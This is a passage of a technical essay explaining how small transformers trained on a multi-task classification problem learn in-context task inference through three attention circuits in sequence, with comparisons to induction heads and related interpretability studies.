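# How transformers learn to infer a task from context: three circuits in sequence beyond the induction head

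## Induction heads and a task that copying cannot solve

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to answer a new query from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model will usually return the fourth word's translation. The ability became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers still disagree about how it works inside the network. The mechanism they understand best is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. That works only if the answer is somewhere in the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on a task that copying cannot reliably solve. The network's accuracy rose in three steps, with a different internal mechanism at each.

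### Attention and circuits

A transformer splits its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector initially represents only the token, and every layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the attention head as the part that moves information by reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. A layer usually has several heads working in parallel.

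For each receiving token *i*, a head computes a score s(*i*, *j*) for every token *j* it could read from, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

p(*i*, *j*) = exp s(*i*, *j*) / Σ exp s(*i*, *k*), with the sum over all *k* ≤ *i*.

The head then adds to token *i* a mixture of what it read from each token *j*, weighted by p(*i*, *j*). When p(*i*, *j*) is large, token *i* "attends to" token *j*. The condition *k* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. So in a prompt that alternates items and labels, a label can receive information about the item just before it, but the item can't receive information about the label that follows it.

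A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable function. It may be a single head, or several heads in different layers, where the later heads depend on the output of the earlier ones.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head is a circuit that, given a sequence [A][B] … [A], raises the probability the model assigns to [B] as the next token. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

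Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the computation into four operations:

1. In layer 1, [B] attends to the token immediately before it, using position alone. The head responsible is the previous-token head.
2. That head writes the content of [A] into [B]'s vector, in a part of the vector separate from [B]'s own content. The position now holds "B, preceded by A".
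3. In layer 2, the final [A] compares its own content with these stored predecessors, finds the match at [B], and attends there.
4. The layer 2 head copies the content of [B] to the final position, where the network reads off its prediction.

The circuit doesn't depend on what [A] and [B] are, so it can complete pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because a head scores each possible source using only that source's vector and the receiver's. The head can't select "the token that came after A" unless an earlier layer has already written A into that token's vector.

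The evidence that induction heads matter comes largely from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then held steady. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but described their evidence for large models as correlational.

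Later work has qualified these findings. The window in which induction heads form is not fixed, and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict it from batch size and context length alone for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, this doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the improvement between early and late tokens is a poor guide to how well a model learns from a handful of examples. In the larger models they tested, that learning depends mainly on heads other than induction heads.

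### A prompt with no answer in it

It is easy to see why other heads would have to be involved. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, give this prompt, based on a task that Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used on language models:

France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan → ?

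"Japan" has no earlier occurrence for an induction head to match. The arrow does, but the words after it are "Paris" and "Madrid". Matching Japan to Spain because both are countries would also lead to "Madrid". "Tokyo" can only come from the model's weights, and the examples indicate which of the many facts about Japan to retrieve. The model has to infer the task (give the capital) and then apply it to the query. Hendel and colleagues found that language models hold the inferred task in an internal activation, called a task vector, but did not explain how the network computes it.

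Olsson and colleagues conjectured that some induction heads do more than copy literally. These heads would match an earlier *A\** that only resembles the current A, then promote something that resembles the *B\** after it. They gave an example of a head that appears to translate between languages in this way, but they could not show mechanistically that induction heads do this in general.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested fairly directly whether tasks like the capitals one depend on copying. They trained two language models of a billion parameters each, one in the normal way and one with every token that an induction head could have predicted left out of the training loss. The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%. On 34 tasks whose answers the model must generate rather than copy, it averaged 19.5% against the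 normal model's 20.6%. When the experimenters also made sure that the right answer did not appear among the examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. These are low scores from small models, but they make it hard to argue that task inference is a by-product of strong copying. Task inference needs its own explanation, which is hard to find by studying a language model trained on the open web.

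### Reddy's classification task

Minegishi and colleagues started from a much smaller experiment by Reddy. In it, a network receives a sequence of items, each followed by its label, and then a final item, the query, whose label it must predict. The items are random vectors grouped into classes, and each class keeps the same label throughout training.

The network can solve this in two ways. It can ignore the examples and memorise the label of every class, which Reddy calls in-weights learning. Or, if the examples include another item of the query's class, it can find that item and copy its label, as an induction head does. To tell the two apart, Reddy tested the trained network on new classes, where memorised labels don't help, and on familiar classes with their labels swapped in the prompt.

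Whether the network learns to copy or memorise depends on the data. More classes and more variation within each class favour copying because they make memorising harder. Repeating the query's class more often among the examples also favours copying. If even some training prompts lack an example to copy, the network ends up memorising, because copying can no longer bring the loss to zero.

When copying did win, accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped, just as the attention pattern of an induction head appeared. During the slow rise, the network picked one of the labels in the prompt more or less at random, which beats picking from all 32. To test whether the network had to learn this crude strategy first, Reddy built a simplified model in which the query could not favour labels over items in general, and accuracy still jumped.

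### Several tasks for the same items

Minegishi and colleagues made one substantive change, replacing the single assignment of labels to classes with *T* assignments, or tasks, each drawn at random and then fixed. Within a prompt, the examples and the correct label for the query all come from the same task. With their default settings, the query's class appears among the examples only by chance.

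This blocks both of Reddy's solutions. Memorisation fails because each item can have up to *T* labels, and the network needs the context to choose between them. Copying fails because the context normally contains no matching item to copy from. The setup is called In-Context Meta-Learning, but "task-inference setting" is a less confusing name because the abbreviation ICML is also the name of the conference where the work was presented.

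A toy case shows what the network has to work with. Take four items, four labels and two tasks:

| Item | Label in task 1 | Label in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fox | red | blue |
| owl | blue | red |
| elk | green | gold |
| bee | gold | green |

Each prompt has two examples followed by a query, with no item repeated. Suppose the query is "fox" and the network has memorised the whole table.

From the query alone, the answer is red or blue. The network is right half the time.

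A model could also use the labels in the prompt without using which items they belong to. If the labels are blue and green, the answer for fox must be red, because fox is not among the examples, so blue belongs to another item, and no two items share a label within a task. If the labels are green and gold, they don't help, because elk and bee carry those two labels in both tasks. Two of the three possible pairs of examples include owl and therefore identify the task, which gives an accuracy of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. The labels don't help without the query, because blue and green could belong to owl and elk under task 1 or to fox and bee under task 2, and only the fact that fox is the query rules out task 2.

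With the item-label pairs, one example is enough to identify the task. "Elk, green" occurs only in task 1, so the fox is red, and the network can answer correctly every time.

The circuits that Minegishi and colleagues found use these three amounts of information, and form in this order.

### The default setup

The real setting is larger and a little messier:

| Quantity | Default |
|---|---|
| Tasks, *T* | 3 |
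| Classes of item, *K* | 64 |
| Labels, *L* | 32 |
| Examples in a prompt, *N* | 4 |
| Noise within a class, ε | 0.1 |
| Probability of including the query's class among the examples, p_B | 0 |

A prompt is therefore nine tokens long: four items, four labels and the query. To answer every query, the network must store 3 × 64 = 192 class-to-label assignments and work out which 64 of them apply.

With half as many labels as classes, different classes share labels, so the correct label for the query sometimes appears in the prompt beside an item of another class. The strict elimination in the toy case therefore no longer works, but an induction head still cannot identify the correct label by matching classes. Setting p_B to zero may not exclude every match. In Reddy's version, prompts without a planted match draw their classes independently, so an item can still share the query's class by chance.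 If the newer setup samples in the same way, about 6% of prompts would contain such a match, too few for copying to solve the task.

An item is not a fixed symbol. Each class *k* has a mean vector μ_k of 63 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/63 so that the vector's length is close to 1. Every time the class comes up, the experimenters draw a fresh noise vector η from the same distribution and compute

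x = (μ_k + εη) / √(1 + ε²).

The denominator keeps each item's length near 1. At ε = 0.1 the classes are tight clusters, and the cosine similarity between an item and its class mean is about 0.995. Items from the fox class differ slightly from one another but are easy to tell apart from owls. Raising ε spreads the clusters out and makes the labels harder to memorise.

Another 65 numbers mark the token's position, with a one in the slot for that position and zeros elsewhere. The nine-token sequence starts at a random slot, so the network has to learn relative positions, such as "the token before this one", instead of fixed ones.

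The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each token's vector separately. This MLP has two layers with 128 hidden units and classifies the query into one of the 32 labels. A standard transformer would have an MLP after every attention layer. Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 prompts. The loss counts only the prediction for the query.

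This design makes the network unusually easy to inspect. The classifier works from the query's vector, so any information it uses from the examples must reach that vector through attention, in at most two steps. For any prompt, two nine-by-nine tables of attention weights fully record which tokens attended to which, and the causal mask sets nearly half the entries to zero.

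## The three circuits and why accuracy stops where it does

Before training, the network can only guess among 32 labels, so it is right about 3% of the time. Accuracy then jumps to 30–40%, later to about 75%, and finally to 100%, and the loss drops at each jump. Minegishi and colleagues inspected the attention weights at each level and found a different pattern every time:

| Phase | Circuit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Accuracy |
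|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-context | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Semi-context | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Full-context | Each label attends to the item before it | Query attends to the labels | 100% |

### Phase 1: the query alone

In the non-context circuit, the query attends mainly to itself in both layers, so its vector contains almost nothing from the examples. The MLP therefore has to predict the label from the query's class. Minegishi and colleagues call this attention pattern "bigram", after the language models that predict each word from the one before it.

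A network in this position can still memorise the three labels that each class has across the three tasks and rule out the other 29. It can't tell which of the three applies, so the best it can do is give each a probability of one third. This reduces the loss from about 3.5 nats (ln 32) to about 1.1 (ln 3) and brings accuracy to roughly 1/*T*.

The exact ceiling should be slightly above a third. If the tasks assign labels independently, about 9% of classes will have the same label in at least two tasks, and the network can predict that label. This raises the best possible accuracy from 33% to about 36%, which is in the middle of the observed range.

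### Phase 2: the query and a set of labels

In the semi-context circuit, the query attends to the four labels in layer 1. Their vectors have not yet been updated by that layer, so each contains only the label's own content and position. The query therefore receives a blend of the four labels, without information about the items that came before them. In layer 2, the query attends to itself, so it gains nothing more from the examples.

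The MLP now has the query's class and a set of labels. In the toy case with the fox and the owl, this information raised accuracy from 1/2 to 5/6. The network still depends on what it memorised in phase 1, since the labels in the prompt can only help it choose among the labels it has stored for the query.

### Phase 3: items joined to their labels

In layer 1 of the full-context circuit, each label attends to the item just before it and takes in that item's content. The label's position then holds something like "green, preceded by elk". In layer 2, the query attends to these positions and so receives information about the item and label of every example. Minegishi and colleagues call the layer 1 pattern "chunk example" because it combines an example into one token.

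Four complete examples are almost always enough to identify the task. If labels are assigned independently, a given wrong task matches any one example 1 time in 32, so it matches all four about one time in a million.

The first layer of this circuit does the same job as the previous-token head in an induction head. In the second layer, the query gathers information from all the examples, rather than finding one matching item and copying its label. The MLP then combines this information with the query's class to retrieve a label from the weights.

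The same network can form an ordinary induction head. When Minegishi and colleagues trained it on a single task and always included one item from the query's class among the examples, accuracy rose in one jump. Layer 1 again joined items to labels, but in layer 2 the query attended strongly to just one pair.

The researchers take the shared first layer as evidence that even simple copying tasks help a network learn to infer tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to train a network on copying, switch it to several tasks, and see whether phase 3 arrives sooner than in a network that starts from scratch.

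The attention maps also make what the network does with the pairs look clearer than it is. There is no MLP between the two attention layers, so a label's vector after layer 1 is a sum of its own content and transformed copies of whatever it attended to. The layer 2 head then adds several of these sums. If the attention weights were the same for all four pairs, the total would be the same no matter which label went with which item, so the pairing can affect the answer only through differences in the attention weights.

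The network may rarely need to know which label goes with which item. It could in principle treat the four items and four labels as two unordered sets, work out which labels the items should have under each task, and pick the task whose labels match. With four different labels, the chance that a wrong task gives the same set is about 1 in 44,000. So an accuracy of 100% shows that the network uses both items and labels, but not that it tracks how they are paired. Shuffling the labels within a prompt is a better test of that.

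### Measuring the patterns during training

Minegishi and colleagues defined three metrics to track the attention patterns over a whole training run, because an attention map shows only one moment. In a prompt with *N* examples, the example items occupy the odd positions, their labels occupy the even positions, and the query is at position 2*N* + 1. As before, p(*i*, *j*) is the weight with which token *i* attends to token *j*.

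- **Bigram:** p(2*N* + 1, 2*N* + 1), the query's attention to itself.
- **Label attention:** Σ p(2*N* + 1, 2*k*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *N*, the query's total attention to the labels.
- **Chunk example:** (1/*N*) Σ p(2*k*, 2*k* − 1), summed over *k* = 1, …, *N*, the average attention from a label to the item before it.

In the last formula, the label attends to the item. The researchers describe this in the text as attention "from x to ℓ", which sounds as if the item were attending to its label, but the causal mask rules that out.

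The three metrics, computed for each layer, shift at nearly the same times as the jumps in accuracy. At the first jump, the bigram metric is high in both layers. At the start of phase 2, it falls sharply in layer 1, where label attention rises, but stays high in layer 2. At the start of phase 3, the chunk example metric rises in layer 1 and label attention rises in layer 2.

These six pieces of evidence are not independent, because the query's attention to itself, to the labels and to the items must add up to one. When label attention rises, at least one of the other two must fall. The chunk example metric is separate because it measures where the labels attend, and a single layer 1 head can change that without changing where the query attends.

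The metrics also show changes in attention better than they show its absolute strength. In the workshop version, Minegishi and colleagues plotted label attention on a scale whose last marked value is 0.4, and chunk example on one whose last marked value is 0.3. With four examples, a head that spread its attention evenly over every token available to it would score 0.44 on label attention and 0.26 on chunk example. The heads evidently do not put nearly all their attention where the names of the patterns suggest. A label attention score near 0.4 is a large change from a score near zero, but distinguishing a head that picks out the labels from one that attends to everything equally also requires the attention maps.

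The researchers placed the boundaries between phases using accuracy alone. They computed

ΔAccuracy = Accuracy(*t* + 100) − Accuracy(*t*),

where *t* is the training step, and marked a boundary wherever the gain exceeded 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. Because the boundaries don't depend on the attention metrics, the match between the two is informative.

A numerical rule is useful here because the plots' logarithmic time axis compresses late training and can make a slow rise look like a jump. At the threshold rate, accuracy would take about 1,600 steps to go from 36% to 75%, which is short in a run plotted to around a million steps. The threshold is a convention, though, and a network that made the same gain more gradually would not count as crossing a boundary.

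### Training with one pattern at a time

Matching timing doesn't show that an attention pattern is responsible for an accuracy level, so Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could use only one phase's pattern. They removed all the other attention circuits at initialisation. For comparison, they also trained a full model with all the patterns available.

The networks with the phase 1 and phase 2 patterns each levelled off at the accuracy of the corresponding phase. The network with the phase 3 pattern reached 100% accuracy in a single rise, while the full model went through the intermediate levels.

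The phase 3 result shows that a network can learn the full-context solution without first having a non-context or semi-context circuit. The full model presumably passes through those stages because gradient descent finds the simpler patterns first, and each of them reduces the loss for a while.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are "directly responsible" for the accuracy in each phase, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the experiment supports. The experiment shows what a network can achieve when it has a given pattern from the start, but not what a full model at the same accuracy depends on. Testing that would require blocking the query's attention to the labels in a full model in phase 2 and checking whether accuracy fell back to about 36%. Minegishi and colleagues do not report such a test, although the attention maps and metrics make such a drop likely.

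The restricted networks help explain why plateaus occur. The accuracy of a network given only the query is limited by the information in the query, however long the network trains. A network given the query and the labels is likewise limited by the information in both. One can calculate these limits without knowing anything about attention.

### How far labels alone can go

Minegishi and colleagues made this calculation for phase 2 in a simplified version of the setting, with two tasks and as many labels as classes. Within a task, every class has its own label, and no class has the same label in both tasks. Each prompt still has four examples, and the examples and the query all come from different classes.

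The query then has two candidate labels, one from each task. As in the toy case, the network can rule out the wrong candidate if that label appears among the examples. Otherwise, it has to guess between the two.

The paper gives the probability that the wrong candidate appears as

p = 1 − C(*K* − 2, 4) / C(*K* − 1, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible contexts that leave out the one class carrying the wrong candidate. It simplifies to (*K* − 5)/(*K* − 1), which gives

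p = 4/(*K* − 1).

This is easy to see directly. One of the *K* − 1 other classes carries the wrong candidate, and four of them are in the prompt. The network is right whenever the wrong candidate appears and half the time otherwise, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1).

| Classes, *K* | Chance that the wrong candidate appears | Label-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
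| 16 | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 56.5% |

With two examples instead of four, p becomes 2/(*K* − 1), and accuracy with four classes is 5/6, as in the toy case. No other use of the labels could do better under these conditions. Every label occurs exactly once in each task, so if neither candidate appears, the four labels in the prompt are equally likely under both tasks.

Minegishi and colleagues then trained networks restricted to the phase 2 pattern with 8, 16 and 32 classes and plotted their accuracy against the formula. They describe the agreement as near-perfect, but they show it only as curves, without numerical accuracies for the trained networks. This is good evidence that a network with the semi-context pattern can extract all the information in the labels in the simplified setting.

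### Where the 75% comes from

The same argument does not explain the 75% plateau in the main run, which has three tasks, 64 classes and 32 labels. With 64 classes, a particular wrong candidate would rarely be among the examples. Even if every class had its own label within each task, ruling out candidates this way would raise accuracy only from 33% to about 36%. And because classes share labels in the main run, seeing a candidate in the prompt doesn't prove it wrong.

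A more likely explanation is that the labels' frequencies reveal the task. Suppose the random assignment gives "red" to five animals in task 1 and to none in task 2. A single "red" in the prompt then rules out task 2, whatever the query is. This could not happen in the simplified setting, because every label was equally common in both tasks.

If each class draws its label independently and uniformly, these imbalances are large. The chance that none of a task's 64 classes receives a particular label is (31/32)^64, or about 13%. There is therefore about a 43% chance (1 − 0.87^4) that the four labels in a prompt include at least one that a particular wrong task never uses. Ruling out wrong tasks this way and guessing among the rest would give an accuracy of about 54%.

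Labels that occur in several tasks also help, because a label that belongs to five classes in one task and one class in another is five times as likely to come up under the first. Let n_τ(ℓ) be the number of classes that have label ℓ in task τ. The probability of seeing four particular labels under that task is then roughly proportional to

n_τ(ℓ₁) × n_τ(ℓ₂) × n_τ(ℓ₃) × n_τ(ℓ₄).

By a rough calculation, a network that chose the task with the largest product and then looked up the query's label for that task would be right between 75% and 80% of the time, which is close to the observed plateau.

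This explanation is an inference, not a result from the paper. It depends on how Minegishi and colleagues assigned the labels, which they describe only as "randomly assigned". If they had given each label to exactly two classes in every task, label frequencies would carry no information, and label-only accuracy would stay below 40%. The 75% plateau fits independent assignment much better. It also fits their introduction's suggestion that the network may first identify tasks from the set of labels alone, which is closer to using frequencies than to ruling out candidates for a particular query.

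The attention maps can't distinguish the two strategies, because both need the query to attend to the labels in layer 1 and then to itself in layer 2. A direct test would be to repeat the main run with every label equally common in every task. If label frequency produces the 75% accuracy, the second plateau should drop almost to the level of the first.

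## When the phases appear, merge or vanish

Accuracy jumped once for copying and three times for task inference, but both numbers can change with the data and the architecture. When Minegishi and colleagues varied these one setting at a time, phases disappeared, merged or blurred.

### What a single jump can mean

The copying run had only one task, so memorising the labels would have worked just as well, but the attention maps show that an induction head caused its single jump.

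The paper reports a second case in which accuracy rose in a single jump, probably for a different reason. It occurred at *T* = 1, when the researchers compared different numbers of tasks. They describe this setup as matching earlier work, but they mention no exception to their default of p_B = 0, which leaves almost nothing to copy. If they kept the default, the network must have memorised the 64 labels using the non-context circuit. That circuit's accuracy ceiling is 1/*T*, or 100% with one task, so the network would have had nothing left to learn.

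Even a jump in accuracy that comes from an induction head can involve several mechanisms. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to match an image of a handwritten character to one of two labelled examples. They reassigned the labels in every prompt, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at 50% at first, the result of guessing between the two labels in the prompt, and then jumped to 99.99%.

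To find out what causes the sudden drop in loss, the researchers fixed some of the network's operations at their ideal values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping. With the previous-token head's work fixed, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. With the matching operation fixed too, the network only had to learn to copy the label, and the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that the sudden drop comes from three interacting operations: joining each label to the item before it, matching the query to the right item, and copying the label to the output.

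A toy model shows how parts that are easy to learn separately can produce a jump together. Suppose a network has to learn three vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, and the loss depends only on their product:

loss = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²,

where the stars mark the correct values. The gradient for each vector is multiplied by the other two. If all three start small, none of them moves much for a long time, and then they all grow at once. If *b* and *c* are already correct, *a* approaches its target smoothly. In the real network, adding classes slowed the matching part and adding labels slowed the copying part, and either change delayed the jump.

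*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar case. Researchers reduced a copying network to 19 parameters and found that three of them, which together form an induction head, drove the drop in loss. Training only those three gave much the same loss curve, shifted slightly earlier.

This suggests why copying and task inference develop differently. The parts of an induction head are of little use until all are in place, so they tend to produce one jump. The non-context and semi-context circuits each improve accuracy on their own, so each can produce a plateau.

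### Changing the data

Minegishi and colleagues changed these properties of the data:

| Property | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, *T* | 1 to 4, then 3 to 18 | Several jumps whenever *T* is at least 2; with more tasks, a lower first plateau and a longer wait |
| Classes, *K* | 32 to 1,024 | 32 skips phase 1; 128 and 256 skip phase 2 |
| Noise within a class, ε | 0.1 to 1 | More noise removes phase 2, and ε = 1 removes phase 1 as well |
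| Skew in class frequency, α | 0 to 1.25 | More skew tends to remove phase 1 or phase 2 |
| Skew in task frequency, β | 0 to 1 | Little change on average, large differences between tasks |
| Examples, *N* | 4 to at least 16 | Several phases up to 8, one from 16 |

With 18 tasks, the network has to store 1,152 labels instead of 192, and the query alone is much less useful for predicting the label. If the tasks assign labels independently, guessing each class's most common label would be right only about 14% of the time.

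The effect of the number of classes is harder to explain. Minegishi and colleagues use their label-only formula to explain why phase 2 is missing at 128 and 256 classes. As *K* grows, the labels add less to what the query already provides, so the second plateau falls towards the first until it is no longer visible. But the formula assumes as many labels as classes, while these runs presumably kept 32 labels. It also doesn't explain why the network skips phase 1 at 32 classes, where the formula predicts label-only accuracy just 6.5 percentage points above that of guessing between two tasks.

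Label frequencies, which probably explain the 75% plateau in the main run, allow higher accuracy here. If each of 32 classes draws its label at random, a task leaves about 36% of the labels unused. Four labels are then usually enough to rule out both wrong tasks, and by a rough calculation, a model using only the labels can reach at most about 90% accuracy. Attending to the labels therefore improves accuracy much more, which could be why phase 1 never appears. With more classes, every task uses every label about equally often, and the limit falls to about 65% for 128 classes and 55% for 256.

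These ceilings are well above the 36% of phase 1, so a network that stopped there would have a visible second plateau. The most likely explanation, though a tentative one, is that the full-context circuit forms before the network has learned to use such small differences in frequency.

The same calculation fits the longer prompts. Labels alone could give about 90% accuracy with eight examples, which leaves room for a plateau, but about 98% with 16, which leaves too little. Minegishi and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that a longer context makes it easier to learn a circuit that uses the context. Both explanations may be true. After training, the network with 16 examples still had the full-context attention pattern, so it wasn't relying on the labels alone.

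### When memorising is hard

Noise and skewed class frequencies both make labels harder to memorise. At ε = 1, two items from the same class have an expected cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.99 at the default. When class frequencies follow 1/*k*^α with α = 1, the most common of 64 classes accounts for 21% of the items and the rarest for 0.3%. Minegishi and colleagues argue that when labels are hard to memorise, a network will use the context instead, and so skip the circuits that depend on memory.

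That argument works for copying, where the context can replace memory, but it doesn't apply well to task inference, because the full-context circuit also retrieves the query's label from the weights. A network that can't memorise the labels can't complete phase 3 either. Perhaps memorising becomes so slow that the right attention patterns are in place by the time the network has memorised the labels, and the previously separate gains merge.

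Skewed class frequencies may also start to make copying worthwhile. If a class can repeat within a prompt by chance, the query's class would appear among the examples in about 23% of prompts at α = 1, up from 6% with equal frequencies.

Minegishi and colleagues also added such repeats deliberately. As they raised p_B, accuracy climbed more smoothly and the phases became less distinct, probably because the network can improve on prompts with a copyable answer at a different time from the rest, so accuracy also rises between the jumps. When they held p_B at 0.25 and put more items from the query's class into those prompts, phase 1 tended to disappear. If all four examples belonged to the query's class, all four labels would be the answer, and a network could succeed on those prompts just by attending to the labels.

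When some tasks are more common than others, accuracy rises at different times for different tasks. At β = 1, the three tasks supply about 55%, 27% and 18% of the prompts. A network that uses only the query does best by giving the label from the most common task, so accuracy on that task rises first. Since all the tasks share one network, a simple description is that the non-context circuit gives the wrong answers for the rarer tasks. Minegishi and colleagues use a less simple one, in which the rarer tasks skip that circuit and go directly to the full-context one.

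### Adding heads and layers

Language models have many heads in each layer and often dozens of layers. In the task-inference setting, adding heads or layers makes the phases harder to see. Networks with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer improved smoothly. In the two-head network, head 1 kept the non-context pattern in both layers, while head 2 ended with the full-context pattern. In the four-head network, two heads had the non-context pattern and two had the full-context pattern.

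Head 2 also went through an intermediate stage. Around step 30,000 it had the semi-context pattern, but accuracy did not jump at that point. Minegishi and colleagues call this hidden circuit emergence.

Minegishi and colleagues' picture of heads specialising in parallel is a little too neat. "Head 2" refers to two heads, one in each layer, that share only a number. Every layer 2 head receives the combined output of all the layer 1 heads, so a circuit can link heads with different numbers. Attention maps also don't show how much each head contributes to the answer. In a network with eight layer 2 heads, Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about 1%, while keeping only that one still gave 98%. The extra heads made learning faster but were mostly redundant by the end of training. Minegishi and colleagues argue that the heads in their network do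 more than duplicate one another, but they don't report removing them one at a time, which would test this.

Depth had a similar effect. Three-layer networks had several jumps, while four- and five-layer networks had no distinct phases. Networks of all three depths still ended up with the full-context pattern in their first two layers.

Two other changes mattered less. A standard transformer with MLPs between its attention layers had the semi-context pattern at 50,000 steps and the full-context pattern at 400,000. A network trained to predict every label in the prompt, instead of just the query's, also learned in phases and ended with the full-context circuit. It couldn't reach 100% accuracy because nothing before the first label indicates the task. The best possible average over all five labels is about 87%.

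### Smooth curves and abrupt changes

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits may also change abruptly in large language models, even though the loss of these models usually falls smoothly. The two-head network shows how this could happen. But they did not track their metrics while a language model trained, and they use "abrupt" loosely, with a numerical threshold for jumps in accuracy but none for changes in attention.

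*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that smooth loss can hide abrupt learning of some kind. A language model's loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if each prediction improves suddenly, as long as they improve at different times. The paper tracked the loss on individual tokens and selected 50 clear examples from across training. Each token's loss fell mainly in one short stretch, and the timing varied widely. Because the paper selected examples with a strong signal, they don't show how typical this pattern is.

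*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated changes in the loss along different directions in a model's weight space. It found groups of related examples, in both arithmetic and English text, that improved together in breakthroughs that did not show in the total loss. The idea goes back at least to *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), where a variant of the language model BERT made a series of breakthroughs while its validation loss fell smoothly.

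These studies measured models' predictions, which need not change at the same pace as the circuits behind them. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The share of its attention on the numbers it needed to add rose gradually during a long plateau, before the loss suddenly fell. When they multiplied the attention on those numbers by ten from the start, the network learned faster.

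The shape of a loss curve doesn't reliably show whether the changes inside a network were sudden or gradual. The suggestion about large models is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the circuits during training.

### Stages in other tasks

Networks also learn quite different problems in stages. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a network with one layer and one head first memorised facts, then combined them, and finally drew analogies between two sets of facts.

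Adding heads and layers doesn't always smooth out the stages, either. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer on Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions change the properties of stones. Each set of rules covers eight of 108 possible stones. The researchers tested the transformer on sets of rules it had not seen in training, so recognising a stored set was not enough.

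In one experiment, the prompt left out a pair of potions with opposite effects, and the network had to infer what one of them did. Leaving out the pair splits the eight stones into two halves, and the answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone. Saha and colleagues could therefore write accuracy as a product:

P(correct) = P(one of the eight) × P(right half, given one of the eight) × P(exact stone, given the right half).

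The first factor reached 100% within about 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The third rose next, and the second rose last, between about epochs 220 and 320. Overall accuracy clearly plateaued between the rises.

Surprisingly, the network could find the exact stone within a half before it could find the right half. It was using a shortcut based on each stone's reward value, which helps to identify which stones are one potion apart. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own half, so a network that picks among the neighbours will usually pick the wrong half. When the researchers hid the starting stone's reward at test time, the order of the last two stages reversed.

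The first stage somewhat resembles the semi-context circuit, since the network uses the set of stones in the prompt before it learns how the potions connect them. The comparison is loose because in Alchemy the answer is always one of those stones.

It isn't clear why plateaus remained here when four layers were enough to remove them in the task-inference setting. The size of the gaps between partial solutions may matter. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied a simpler prediction task in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They found that several heads first learned the same pattern and only later specialised, and that the stages were clearer when the patterns differed more in importance.

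The Alchemy curves also come from the most successful runs. Saha and colleagues plotted the earliest run to converge for each of three random seeds, and only about 7% of the 54 runs in the missing-potion experiment completed the last stage within 1,000 epochs. The failed runs also learned in stages but got stuck before the end. Freezing a layer soon after the first stage delayed or prevented the later stages, which is good evidence that those layers still needed to change. The researchers did not locate the circuits involved, so it is unknown whether each plateau in Alchemy has its own attention pattern.

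## Recognising stored tasks, and the evidence from language models

Minegishi and colleagues call their setting meta-learning, which usually means learning how to learn new tasks. But the same three tasks recur throughout training, so their network can memorise them all and use the prompt only to choose among them, without learning how to learn new ones. The paper reports no test on a task that was absent from training.

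No network could pass such a test anyway, because each task assigns its labels at random, and four examples from a new task give no information about the label of a fifth class. The network could answer only by copying a label from the examples, which requires the query's class to be among them. Saha and colleagues could test their network on unseen sets of rules because the rules in Alchemy have a structure that carries over from one set to the next.

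### Recognition and learning

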